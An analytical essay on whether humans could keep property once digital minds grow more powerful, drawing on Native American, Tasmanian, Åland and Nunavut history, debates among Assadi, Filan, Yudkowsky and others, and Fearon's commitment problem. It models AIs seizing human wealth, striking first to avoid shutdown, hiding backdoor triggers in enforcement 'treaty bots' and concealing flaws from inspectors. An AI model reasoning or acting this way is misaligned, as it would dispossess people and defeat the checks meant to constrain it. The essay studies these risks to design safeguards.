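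The Dawes Act of 1887 took land from Native American tribes without relocating them. It divided tribal land into individual plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and the government opened much of the rest to settlers as surplus. Once the plots passed out of federal trust, their owners could sell them or lose them for unpaid taxes, and many did. Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. This was a loss of 65%, or about 2.2% a year.

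In the middle of this period the Supreme Court removed the treaties' remaining protection. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache barred anyone from taking more of their reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men agreed. Congress opened the land to settlers anyway. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Court held that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe and that judges would presume it had acted in good faith, which left the stronger party to decide whether the agreement still applied.

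Later courts awarded money but did not return land. Congress took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, after gold was discovered there, in breach of an 1868 treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million. The Sioux have refused it ever since because they want the hills back. A share of wealth can compensate people for most losses, but not for the loss of a particular place they refuse to sell.

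Tasmania's Aboriginal people had no treaty. When British settlers arrived in 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people probably lived on the island, and the settlers soon wanted their hunting grounds for sheep pasture. The governor declared martial law in 1828. By the mid-1830s about 200 survivors were living in exile on Flinders Island, where most of them died. Assadi regards this as the clearest case in which taking everything was in the stronger side's interest, and says that the British had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. The second claim is too strong, because the colonial government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, spent years persuading bands to go to Flinders Island under his protection, which proved nearly useless. Thousands of descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today.

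Assadi also points out that conquerors seldom take everything. Under the British Raj, some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. That helps humans who mainly want to keep some wealth, but not someone whose own valley is in the part the conquerors take.

### Reserves that have lasted

Åland is a group of islands between Finland and Sweden with about 30,000 people. When Finland became independent, nearly all the islanders spoke Swedish, and both countries wanted the islands. In June 1921 the Council of the League of Nations gave them to Finland, on condition that Finland protect the islanders' language, customs and local control of land. Ten states signed a convention that October to keep the islands neutral and free of troops. Åland has its own parliament and a seat in Finland's, and Finland cannot change the law on Åland's autonomy unless Åland's parliament agrees. People without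 regional citizenship face limits on owning land there, though a Finnish citizen who moves to Åland and speaks Swedish can apply for it after five years. The guarantee has lasted 105 years, although the League no longer exists.

Åland's entry rule is a useful model because it protects a community without excluding anyone for what they are. A human zone that admitted digital minds after years of residence, on terms its members set, would be easier to defend against the charge of racial segregation than one that banned them outright. But the zone might fill up with digital minds, a problem Åland avoids because few Finns want to move there.

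In 1993, the Inuit of northern Canada signed an agreement that gave them title to about 350,000 square kilometres, roughly a sixth of the land it covered, with mineral rights on about a tenth of that. They also received about C$1.1 billion over 14 years and a promise of their own territory, Nunavut, which was created in 1999. In exchange, they gave up their older claims to the rest. The Canadian constitution protects the agreement. In 2006, the Inuit organisation that oversees it sued the federal government, claiming it had not kept its side, and won a settlement of C$255.5 million in 2015.

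Some reserves protect people who do not know the reserve exists. India made North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, a protected tribal reserve under a 1956 regulation, and stopped trying to contact the islanders in the 1990s. Outsiders may not come within five kilometres. The authorities prosecuted no islanders for killing an American missionary who landed there in 2018. Brazil adopted a similar no-contact rule for isolated peoples in the Amazon in 1987, after disease had killed a large share of many groups soon after first contact. Brazil's rule works less well because miners and loggers want the forest's minerals and timber.

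### What separated the two groups

| Case | Outside guarantor | Value of the land to the stronger side | Access to its courts | Political voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee, to 1838 | none | high (farmland, gold) | won, but nobody enforced the ruling | none |
| US reservations, 1887–1934 | none | high (farmland) | lost | little |
| Tasmania, from 1803 | none | high (pasture) | almost none | none |
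| Åland, from 1921 | the League and treaty states | moderate (strategic position) | full | own parliament and a national seat |
| Nunavut, from 1993 | none | low, apart from some mines | full, and used with success | majority in its own territory |
| North Sentinel, from 1956 | none | very low | none in practice | none |

The value of the land best distinguishes the reserves that lasted from those that were taken. Yudkowsky draws the same lesson from the Americas, arguing that trade does not protect people whose land is worth more to a stronger neighbour than their work is. The people of North Sentinel have kept their reserve without a treaty, a lawyer or a vote, and it is about the least useful land in India. Timing is therefore very important for a human reserve. While digital minds depend on Earth for rock, energy and somewhere to put their machines, Earth resembles Georgia in 1830. Once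 they can get all of these more cheaply in space, it is closer to North Sentinel.

A shared legal system helped only where somebody would enforce it. The Cherokee lost their land even though they had won in court, because nobody enforced the ruling. The Inuit won a settlement and received the money. The constitution supported their claim, and they could vote for the governments that had to obey it. Outside guarantors seem less necessary, since only Åland had them, but Åland is the one lasting case where the land had military value and two states had disputed it.

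The relative size of the populations does not explain much about why some reserves lasted. There were about 750 Americans for each Cherokee around 1830, and Canada has about a thousand people for each resident of Nunavut. But six cases are too few to isolate a cause, and all the reserves that lasted date from 1921 or later. Ideas about conquest and race had changed by then, and may have protected these reserves more than any clause in the agreements did.

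### How a human reserve would differ

Unlike the Cherokee, who negotiated with a power already growing around them, humans could write the terms before a stronger party exists, while they still own the land, run the courts and decide which minds to build. They could also design those minds to care about keeping the agreement, which no tribe could do with settlers. If that worked and lasted, it would protect humans better than all the protections in the table. But humans would then be relying on it instead of those protections, and no historical reserve has tested it.

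The gap in ability would be far larger than in any of these cases. A Cherokee leader could learn English, read a treaty and hire one of the best lawyers in the country. Humans facing minds that think a thousand times faster might need digital advisers even to understand what they were signing. Speed would also change how much a long record proves. Such a mind would experience the equivalent of Åland's 105 years in 38 days, and a neighbour who had kept a promise for 38 days would not have proved much.

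Assadi guesses from history that AIs are more likely to take human property if a sharply separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society than if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also include humans. Moravec's plan would deliberately create the more dangerous situation by putting humans and the strongest minds on opposite sides of a border, with no common law and less and less contact as Earth falls behind. Tegmark's mixed zones would keep more of the ties Assadi has in mind, because humans and digital minds there would own neighbouring property and use the same courts. A design that drew on both would reserve some land for humans alone, surround it with places where everyone lived under one law, and extend that law into space before the first company moved there.

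## Whether digital minds would gain by seizing human property

Most of the reserves that lasted were on land the stronger side did not need. Humans living beside digital minds would also own things those minds could use at once, such as computers, power stations and shares in companies. Once digital minds could win a fight, the human share would depend on whether those minds would gain from expropriation, which means taking property by force or by law without the owners' consent or fair payment. Some writers expect powerful minds to take everything because nothing would stop them. Others think a society of many digital minds would lose more than it gained by doing so.

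### Why the size of a fortune proves little

Yudkowsky compared Earth's sunlight to $77 of Arnault's fortune to refute one claim, that superintelligences will leave humans alone because the solar system is so large. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", but in Yudkowsky's view almost everything depends on whether he wants to. Arnault could pay for only about two billion favours at $77 each, and there are far more than two billion things he could do for that price.

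A digital mind that wanted only a few gigawatts would have no reason to take more. Yudkowsky doubts that all digital minds would be so modest. If an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. He argues that companies train AIs to persist by training them on harder and harder problems. Even a lazy mind might find it easiest to build a tireless servant.

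Small gains would matter to an ambitious mind. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that living things store a lot of energy. By his rough recollection, burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to that area in a day. A mind that used this energy to launch its probes slightly sooner would reach some galaxies that would otherwise recede out of range.

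One reply is that digital minds would need to care about humans only very slightly to spare them. A trillionth of the Sun's output would give each of eight billion people about 48 kilowatts, some 19 times what the average person uses now. Leaving Earth its natural sunlight would take about 450 trillionths.

How much a mind loses by sparing humans also depends on how patient it is, as a comment in the online exchange *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* suggests. If working around the humans on Earth delays its expansion into space by one month, a mind that discounts the future at 30% a year loses about 2.5% of everything it values, which is 250 times the compromise share. A mind that does not discount the future loses only the galaxies that move out of reach in that month, about one part in 60 billion, because the reachable universe shrinks by roughly one part in five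 billion a year. Slight care for humans would therefore protect them well from patient minds but poorly from impatient ones.

Humans might also have to compete for an AI's care. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines a future AI asking why it should give humans a planet when every earlier AI model would then want one too and humans did so little to preserve other species. Others reply that humans are unusual because they made the first AIs, and that they would only be asking to stay on Earth.

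The second answer shows a weakness in the comparison with Arnault, since refusing to give a stranger $77 is different from robbing her of it. Another commenter asks whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. Even if he had no affection for her, he would see that nobody would trust him afterwards. A third commenter adds that the attackers would have to overcome their victims' resistance and any laws protecting them, for raw materials they could find elsewhere. Human bodies make up less than a ten-trillionth of Earth's mass, so the attackers would gain human property, not human atoms. Whether that property was worth the loss of trust would depend on who else would find out.

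### Property as a rule that protects its followers

Assadi builds his case on that loss of trust. He treats property as the solution to a coordination game, a situation in which everyone does best by following the same rule as the others, as with driving on one side of the road. If nobody owned houses, he told Filan, people would have to go door to door each day looking for an empty one. Ownership also gives people a reason to work, since a restaurant owner who might lose the place tomorrow has little reason to clean the floors.

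Assadi thinks large societies came to protect property because it was useful, not because people respect it by instinct. Hunter-gatherers often make a successful hunter share his kill, and may ridicule, shun or even murder him if he refuses. If Assadi is right, minds with no human instincts could have the same reason to protect property.

His main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and could win a war if Alaskans resisted. They would gain about $3,000 per person. But American households own roughly $170 trillion, so the gain would disappear if fear of being next reduced the value of everyone else's property by 0.6%.

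Assadi's real-world example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned grain and banned private trade. Assadi reports that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Economic historians usually give similar figures, with output in 1921 at about 21% of its 1913 level in large-scale industry, 31% in all industry including small workshops, and 60% in agriculture.

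However, those figures also reflect the world war, revolution, civil war and start of a famine that Russia went through between 1913 and 1921. The recovery is better evidence for Assadi. In 1921 Lenin replaced requisitioning with a tax and let peasants sell what was left, and farm output was back near its pre-war level by the mid-1920s.

The Russian landlords who lost their estates in 1917 never got them back, and the state kept the largest factories. Peasants sowed less when soldiers took their grain and more when they could sell it. The landlords' fate seems to have mattered much less to the harvest. Japan is a clearer example. Between 1946 and 1950 its government forced landlords to sell most of the country's rented farmland, at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless, and passed the land on to the tenants. The economy then grew quickly for more than twenty years. Humans living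 on dividends would be in the position of the landlords, not the peasants.

Seizing one group's property can endanger similar owners without endangering everyone, as the dissolution of the English monasteries shows. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed some 800 religious houses and took their land, by some estimates a quarter of the country's farmland. The landowners who bought it from him became defenders of the new arrangement. In 1547 the Crown also took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. But ordinary landowners had little reason to think they would be next, and English property law survived. An AI that saw humans lose their property would have to judge whether its own position was more like that of the chantries or that of ordinary landowners.

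### Minds that expect to become obsolete

Filan objects that useful AIs could feel quite safe seizing the property of those who produce nothing, as long as they left everyone else alone. Alaskans work, can fight back and resemble the people who would rob them, whereas humans in an economy run by AIs might not work, be able to fight back or resemble the AIs.

Assadi ranks humans below three groups of AIs, A, B and C, each more capable than the last. The A AIs still do useful work, but they can see that one day they will be in the same position as humans, with savings but no useful work to sell. A rule that lets those who are useful seize the property of those who are not would therefore be bad for anyone who expects to stop being useful.

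A simple calculation shows when this fear is enough. Suppose that humans hold a fraction h of all wealth, and that the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Every AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Let q be the added chance that an AI later loses everything because of the precedent. It gains on average only if (1 − q)/(1 − h) is greater than 1, which simplifies to:

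q < h

If humans hold a 0.01% share, an AI should expect to lose by seizing it if it thinks doing so raises its own risk of being robbed by more than one in ten thousand, whereas with a 10% share the added risk must exceed one in ten. Even a weak fear of being robbed can therefore protect a small share. An AI might think there is only a 1% chance that later minds will make it obsolete, and only a 5% chance that the precedent it set with humans would then decide whether they rob it. Seizure would still add 0.05% to its risk, five times the 0.01% share.

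This argument for sparing humans works only if no one knows which generation of AIs will be the last. A generation known to be the last could rob obsolete AIs and humans without fear of being robbed in turn. The generation before it would expect to be robbed whatever it did to humans, so it would have no reason to spare them. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier generation, back to the A AIs. Filan suggests that progress could end once engineers have found the best possible use for each atom. Assadi replies that the economy could still change, since the AIs best at making one fashionable toy might not be best at making the next.

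AIs that could upgrade themselves forever would not fear obsolescence. Assadi asks why humans could not upgrade too. Filan thinks upgrading would be harder for humans, because designers can build AIs to be easy to improve and nobody designed the human brain.

Even the most capable AIs might need weaker ones. Filan imagines that the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker ones do 40% and humans do none. If the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same pay. Suppose that pay is proportional to work and takes up nearly all output, and that humans live on 0.01% of output. A 1% rise in the weaker AIs' wages would then cost 0.4% of output, forty times what the best AIs gained by taking the humans' share. If humans lived on 10% of output, the robbery would lose money only if those wages rose by more than 25%.

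Filan replies that the best AIs could also destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured hardware, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi answers that threatened AIs could destroy their own computers first, since a computer is much easier to ruin than land. He also expects that simple, repetitive work will always suit small models, so the conquerors would soon have to build more of the AIs they had destroyed.

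Filan's hardest question is about pigs, which humans kill without worrying about the example this sets for stronger minds. Assadi replies that pigs follow no rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how future AIs might judge them, but AIs won't be able to avoid the thought. Filan points out that people who work on AI risk have certainly had the thought, and most of them still eat meat. This is weak evidence about AIs, but it counts against the idea that noticing a possible precedent is enough to restrain anyone.

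### Three rival rules

Digital minds might replace today's property system with another one. Assadi considers three alternatives, and all of them leave humans with nothing.

His argument fails, as he admits, if one superintelligent mind owns everything, because a mind that could do everything itself would have no trading partners to frighten. He therefore has to argue that no single mind will leap ahead, and he uses a model by Davidson and Eth in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. When AIs do the research, better software leads to more research. If r is 0.7, the first doubling of effort adds 0.7 of a doubling in efficiency, the next round adds about half a doubling, and the gains keep shrinking until they total a little over two doublings. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last and progress explodes.

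Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. But that research had a growing supply of chips and data. In a sudden explosion there would be no time to build more chips, and AIs would have to produce their own data. He puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5–10%.

Minds that could coordinate perfectly would need no general rule against theft, because they could rob everyone else and still keep their promises to one another. Assadi replies that even fully rational parties can fail to agree, because each hides what it knows and none can bind its future self. AIs could show each other their code, but nobody, including the AIs themselves, can read a neural network well enough to predict what it will do. Treaty bots, AIs that the parties build together to enforce an agreement, would help, though one side might hide a weakness in them.

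This reply may overstate how much coordination the robbers would need. They would only have to make one reliable promise, to rob humans and then stop. By the calculation above, the promise must be 90% reliable if humans hold 10% of all wealth, and 99.99% reliable if they hold 0.01%. Good but imperfect coordination could endanger a 10% share but not a 0.01% share.

Assadi also points out that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, though it is far more sophisticated than he is. But a government much stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller, and humans in Assadi's future might have no such protector.

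The most convenient rule for seizers is that only AIs own property. An AI can become obsolete, but it cannot become a biological human, so it need not fear that the rule will one day exclude it. Assadi answers that the world can be divided in many natural ways, few of which lead to war. Wars of extermination have usually come from irrational ideology, or from threats that one side felt it had to carry out. He sees no reason why AIs should all be on one side, since partnerships of humans and AIs could oppose each other.

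He thinks humans could create the division between themselves and AIs by denying AIs any rights. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate killing, as in 1804, when Haiti's ruler Dessalines ordered the deaths of the French who remained there. If AIs and humans owned companies together, a division between them would split every firm's owners. Emulated people with biological relatives would blur the division further.

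Assadi expects AIs to be better than humans at some tasks and worse at others for years, so the two will have to work together and AIs will accumulate savings under human law. When human work becomes worthless, AIs would be "stuck with" the property system they inherited. In the few cases where a conqueror took nearly everything, such as Tasmania, the two sides had never shared a legal system. He puts the risk of an outcome like human extinction at about 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are guesses, but even the main defender of AI property rights expects them to remove only about half the risk.

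A slow transition with many AIs has its own danger. Filan asks what happens if each AI has a 0.5% chance of starting to seize human property and others join in once one has begun. The chance that at least one starts is 39% with a hundred independent AIs and over 99% with a thousand. Assadi replies that the others might stop the first thief, because they would want to protect the system. So having many AIs protects human property only if those who would defend it can act before the thieves gather enough allies.

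### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue. Their argument relies on the profits of trade rather than on AIs' fear that their own property would be seized next. Under present law, a company may shut down or retrain any AI whose goals differ from its own, so such an AI has reason to strike first, and humans have reason to strike before it does. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down.

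The situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The invented payoffs below illustrate this, with the humans' payoff first in each pair and the AIs' second.

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

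Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a side that was destroyed could not enforce it. But they could make many small bargains, such as an AI supplying a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Suppose such trade is worth 4 to each side over the years. Lasting peace is then worth 7 to each side and a surprise attack is still worth 5 to the attacker, so neither would want to attack a peaceful partner. Each would still do better to attack if it expected the other to attack, so trade makes peace possible but not certain.

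This depends on humans having something to sell. Suppose human work loses its value and trade is worth only 1 to the AIs. Peace is then worth 4 to them and attacking is worth 5. Humans could still sell land or lease out computers, but the AIs could take those by attacking. To change the AIs' choice, humans must offer something the AIs would lose by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein think that human work could keep its value for longer than many people expect. AI labour might become so valuable that AIs would still hire humans for lesser tasks. In an online discussion, *AI rights for human safety*, they also point to cost disease. As factories became more productive in the twentieth century, manufacturing took a smaller share of spending, and work that machines could not speed up took a larger one. If AIs made nearly everything cheap, they might spend more on work that still needed humans.

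Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, explains why copying weakens the first argument. A surgeon hires an assistant because she cannot operate and answer the telephone at the same time. A digital surgeon can start another copy of itself, so handing a task to a human saves it only the cost of running that copy. Comparative advantage sets no floor on wages, as Barnett also argued. If human wages fell to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, the trouble of dealing with slow human workers could make them not worth hiring. With copying, the argument from cost disease holds only if digital minds want something no copy can provide, such as the company of a biological human.

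Even when trade is profitable, theft may be more profitable, as Yudkowsky argued about the Americas. In his example, a country needs 26 hours of work to supply itself with hot dogs and buns, and trading with a less productive neighbour saves it one hour. If taking the neighbour's land would save it two hours, it has a selfish reason to do so. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but many owners found that the work no longer covered the cost of hay.

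Assadi's argument is meant for the case where humans are pure rentiers with nothing to offer in trade. He argues that AIs that robbed them would lose the confidence of other AIs. This argument still works when Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade no longer does, but unlike theirs, it requires AIs to see humans as relevantly like themselves.

### Who would enforce the rule

Kulveit thinks economists take stable property for granted. In practice, a property right is often a row in a database kept by a state or a company. It holds because someone can detect violations and has enough force, and the will, to stop them. Past totalitarian and colonial regimes show how much private property depends on power. Anyone who assumes that property will be stable after human work loses its value is therefore assuming something about who will govern.

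His criticism also applies to the coordination game. Drivers keep to one side of the road without police because breaking the rule puts them in immediate danger. A thief, however, profits immediately, while the damage to general confidence is spread across everybody. Unless others are willing to punish theft, each AI could hope to be the one that stole while the rest kept the system going. Assadi's AIs would have to punish theft themselves, and they would do so only if enforcement hurt them less than the loss of confidence.

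Sceptics doubt that today's shareholders will one day own galaxies. Hostile AIs would leave nobody with anything, truly benevolent AIs might share wealth out according to need, and AIs that obey the head of one company might let him take it all. Those who expect property rights to continue reply that AIs might behave like conscientious employees who serve their users and obey the law. Existing owners and officials would ask such AIs for advice, and the old property system would carry over because nobody had the time or the power to replace it. The reply is plausible, but it relies on training AIs to respect the law, and AIs that did so would be safe to live alongside even if they could gain by theft.

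Ending property need not harm humans if it is done benevolently, because they could lose ownership of their wealth and still have its benefits. An Astral Codex Ten essay describes a possible future in which well-aligned superintelligences gradually level out human inequalities, perhaps after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two, though the essay is not optimistic that companies would build such systems.

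Others argue for giving AIs a stake in the law while humans still have something to bargain with. Humans own the factories, computers and power contracts, and early AIs will need human labor. Outlaw AIs could build their own economy in a desert, but they would grow more slowly than AIs that leased existing facilities. Supporters compare the eventual arrangement to pensions. A well-paid American gives up about a fifth of her income to support retired people she has never met, because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. She might leave if the rate were 99%. The compromise share would be a burden about 2,000 times lighter than her current one. Critics reply that retired people have votes, and that groups such as Europe's aristocracy rarely kept their political power for long after losing their economic power.

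The idea also needs someone to build AIs that can keep their own wages. Filan suspects the idea amounts to a hidden proposal to pause AI development, since few companies would pay to create a worker who could leave. Assadi suggests companies could train AIs to hand over most of their pay willingly, or could have a legal right to part of each AI's earnings. Filan replies that a company that could train AIs to be so generous could train them to do whatever it wanted, and would not need property rights for safety. Assadi answers that the first AIs may be easy to align but their successors' values will drift, so property rights should be in place before alignment begins to fail.

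### When restraint pays

Under all of these arguments, a selfish mind leaves human property alone only when it would lose more by taking the property than the property is worth. The table compares rough estimates of these losses with two human shares, using the invented figures above except in the last row.

| Situation | Cost of seizing, as a share of wealth or output | Does restraint pay if humans hold 0.01%? | If humans hold 10%? |
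|---|---|---|---|
| One mind that needs nobody else | almost none | no | no |
| Many minds, certain that only humans will ever be robbed | almost none | no | no |
| Minds with a small fear of being next | 0.05% | yes | no |
| Top minds whose workers demand 1% more pay | 0.4% | yes | no |
| Early minds that would lose the fight half the time | 50% | yes | yes |

A large human share is safe only while digital minds might lose if they tried to seize it. A very small share is safe under a much wider range of conditions, because almost any doubt or dependence among digital minds makes seizing it not worthwhile. Humans therefore have a selfish reason to accept something like the compromise policy instead of a tenth of all wealth. But the share must be small by the time digital minds can win, and lawful erosion may be too slow to shrink it in time. In the earlier base case, a 10% share was still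 0.5% after a century, slightly too large to be safe even with the wage rise in the fourth row.

Digital minds could also take only part of the human share, which would cause less alarm than taking all of it. Assadi does not rule this out. Jefferson's land policy relied on half-forced sales, and Assadi calls it economically rational, though not just. He also expects some people to lose property in future wars and revolutions. His argument is a much stronger reason to expect that humans will keep some property than that they will keep any particular percentage.

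In the first two rows, no human share is small enough to be safe from seizure. A mind that depends on nobody has no selfish reason to leave humans even the sunlight that reaches Earth. Neither do minds that can agree to rob only humans and trust one another to keep the agreement. In either case, humans would be safe only if the minds cared about them at least slightly or had accepted limits they could not later remove.

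## Making the guarantee binding

Humans will probably never be in a better position than now to ask for limits that digital minds cannot later remove. If digital minds come to do most of the work and thinking, humans will have little left to offer or threaten. An early digital mind could sincerely promise to respect the human share, but its successors would have to keep that promise when they had very little to lose by breaking it.

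### Promises from the side that is growing stronger

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to use the power it will have later. Its neighbour knows this and may attack while it can still win. The neighbour may do so even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because its rival could later be strong enough to dictate much worse peace terms. This can happen even when neither side is greedy or misinformed and both want the same deal, because nobody can enforce it.

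Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans could try to shut down all digital minds today with a 95% chance of success, but would lose 30% of everything they could ever gain by trying. On a scale where having everything is worth 1, the attempt is worth 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. With logarithmic wants and solar-scale growth, the compromise policy is worth 0.70, so humans should prefer it if digital minds will still honour it after they become stronger. If a broken deal is worth nothing, humans should accept the compromise only if they think it at least 93% likely to hold. For people whose wants level off, the compromise is worth almost 1, so about 65% is enough. These figures may overstate the value of the attack, because they leave out the growth that humans might lose by shutting down digital minds.

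Humans would lose less by refusing to build such minds than by fighting them. So anyone who wants digital minds to exist also has a reason to find a promise humans can believe.

People usually keep their word partly because they want to deal with each other again. Fearon explains why this fails when one betrayal is final. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to be neighbours for a long time doesn't protect them, because a dead man can't retaliate. Humans who had lost everything to digital minds would also be unable to punish them.

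Another danger is giving away sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed that he would use the advantage to press for more, and this led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism lies behind such cases, as well as preventive wars and surprise attacks. For humans, the equivalent of the islands might be power stations, chip factories or votes. A government that sold a tenth of its power stations to digital minds in return for a promise would also be selling some of its means of enforcing that promise.

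Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes protect itself from attack by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Early digital minds could similarly leave humans in control of chip factories or accept a cap on the computing power they own. The cap would reassure humans until some digital mind could build a factory of its own.

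Human states also have a commitment problem with each other. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies Fearon's theory to rival states and warns that one might start a pre-emptive war before another develops superintelligence. A government that feared its neighbours might give its own digital minds more power than it thought safe.

### Eight hundred upheavals in one lifetime

Even a promise that usually survives a crisis might not last long. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at their historical intervals, but measured in digital rather than human time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a lifetime.

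Suppose that an upheaval serious enough to threaten property comes once every 100 years as digital minds experience time, and that their society runs 1,000 times faster than ours. Humans would then face one about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year life. If humans have a 1% chance of losing everything each time, their chance of still holding their share after 80 years is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. That chance would fall below one half within seven years. If each upheaval instead took 1% of what humans had left, they would end with about 0.03% of their original share.

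| Speed of digital society | Upheavals in 80 years | Chance of keeping the share, 1% risk each time | 0.1% risk | 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as ours | 0.8 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10 times | 8 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 times | 80 | 45% | 92% | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 800 | 0.03% | 45% | 92% |

Upheavals might not speed up as much as thought does. Armies and mines have to move matter, which takes time however fast the minds directing them are. A revolution carried out through arguments and stolen passwords could move much faster. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, because an arrangement that has survived a hundred upheavals is probably sturdy. Someone who thinks the risk per upheaval is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% should give the arrangement about a 50% chance of lasting through all 800. If it survives the first hundred, she should raise that to about 73%.

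At the highest speed in the table, a 90% chance of keeping the share for one lifetime requires the risk of losing it to be below about one in 7,600 per upheaval. Human history is too short to show that any institution is that reliable, since at one upheaval a century the record would have to cover 760,000 years. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

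### How English lenders came to trust the Crown

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe two ways a ruler can make his promises believable. He can keep them until people trust him, or he can accept constraints that prevent him from breaking them. North and Weingast think the first method has seldom worked, because rulers under financial strain eventually break their word. A king who may lose his throne in a war this year cares little about his credit ten years from now.

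Rulers also turned on their lenders after finding new ones. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France took the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances. Digital minds that no longer needed human workers or human-owned computers would have the same opportunity to take human wealth.

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They got their money back in 1628. By the 1630s the Crown could borrow neither in London nor abroad. Later Stuart kings also tried to control who opposed them in Parliament by giving new charters to boroughs that elected its members. In the mid-1680s the rechartered boroughs elected 104 members, only one of them from the opposition Whigs.

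After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer raise taxes or change the terms of its loans without Parliament's consent. Parliament could audit its spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast give two reasons why the king obeyed. The Crown's opponents had removed two kings, Charles I and James II, within forty years, so he could expect to be removed too if he disobeyed. Parliament also gave him enough tax revenue to make obedience worthwhile, and he used it to fight France. Parliament could not easily seize people's wealth itself, because only the Crown could propose spending and independent courts protected private rights.

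Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders now trusted the state. *1689 Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created* adds that the rate on government bonds fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1739. But *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports that critics think the most important reforms came before 1688, and that neither interest rates nor the protection of property improved sharply afterwards. The article itself credits the Revolution, but for different reforms.

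Even on North and Weingast's account, humans could copy only part of the settlement. England's lenders sat in Parliament and belonged to the class that had deposed two kings. Humans would start with that kind of strength and then lose it, so they would need enforcement that did not depend on their own power. They would also need protection against rigged electorates. The Stuarts rigged theirs by rewriting charters, and a digital faction could do it far faster by creating new voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies herself might have to share her one vote with the copies.

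### Treaty bots that both sides can trust

A treaty bot could go on protecting humans after they became weak. Bostrom and Shulman think many treaty bots would need at least human-level ability, because they would have to interpret an agreement as well as carry it out. That ability would allow deals that depend on judgement. A contract that promises every human a good life is hard to enforce because somebody has to decide what counts as one. A treaty bot could decide whether a rise in food prices had broken that promise, or whether a new ring of solar collectors was warming Earth more than the parties had agreed. It could then cut the offender's power supply or return what the offender had taken.

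A treaty bot might need to look inside private computers to find offenders. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that has full access to a machine, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the inspection. This would protect privacy better than a human search, if everyone could check that the inspector worked as its makers claimed.

Two parties that distrust each other could build the bot together and make its workings transparent to both. This fails if one party can hide a flaw from the other, and humans would be the party unable to find it. Changing a few of the bot's billions of parameters might make it stand down whenever it encountered a particular phrase, and nobody can yet check a large neural network for every such trick.

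Alternatively, humans, as the less capable party, could design the bot alone, and digital minds could inspect it before accepting it. Humans would not have to fear sabotage, because no digital mind would have worked on the design. But they might not be able to design a bot that could enforce anything against much cleverer minds. The digital minds might also find a mistake in the design and not report it, so that they could exploit it later.

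Humans could pay rival digital minds to report flaws. Suppose ten unrelated inspectors each have a 50% chance of finding a flaw and, if they find it, a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If all ten are copies of one mind that find and conceal the same things, the chance is only 15%. So humans would gain much more from inspectors with different designs and interests than from many copies of the same one.

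Timing makes this harder. Humans are most able to build a treaty bot early, but an early bot would have to withstand ever more capable minds with centuries of subjective time to study it. If digital engineers upgraded the bot, they could hide a flaw in any upgrade. If it upgraded itself, humans would have to trust that its aims stayed the same.

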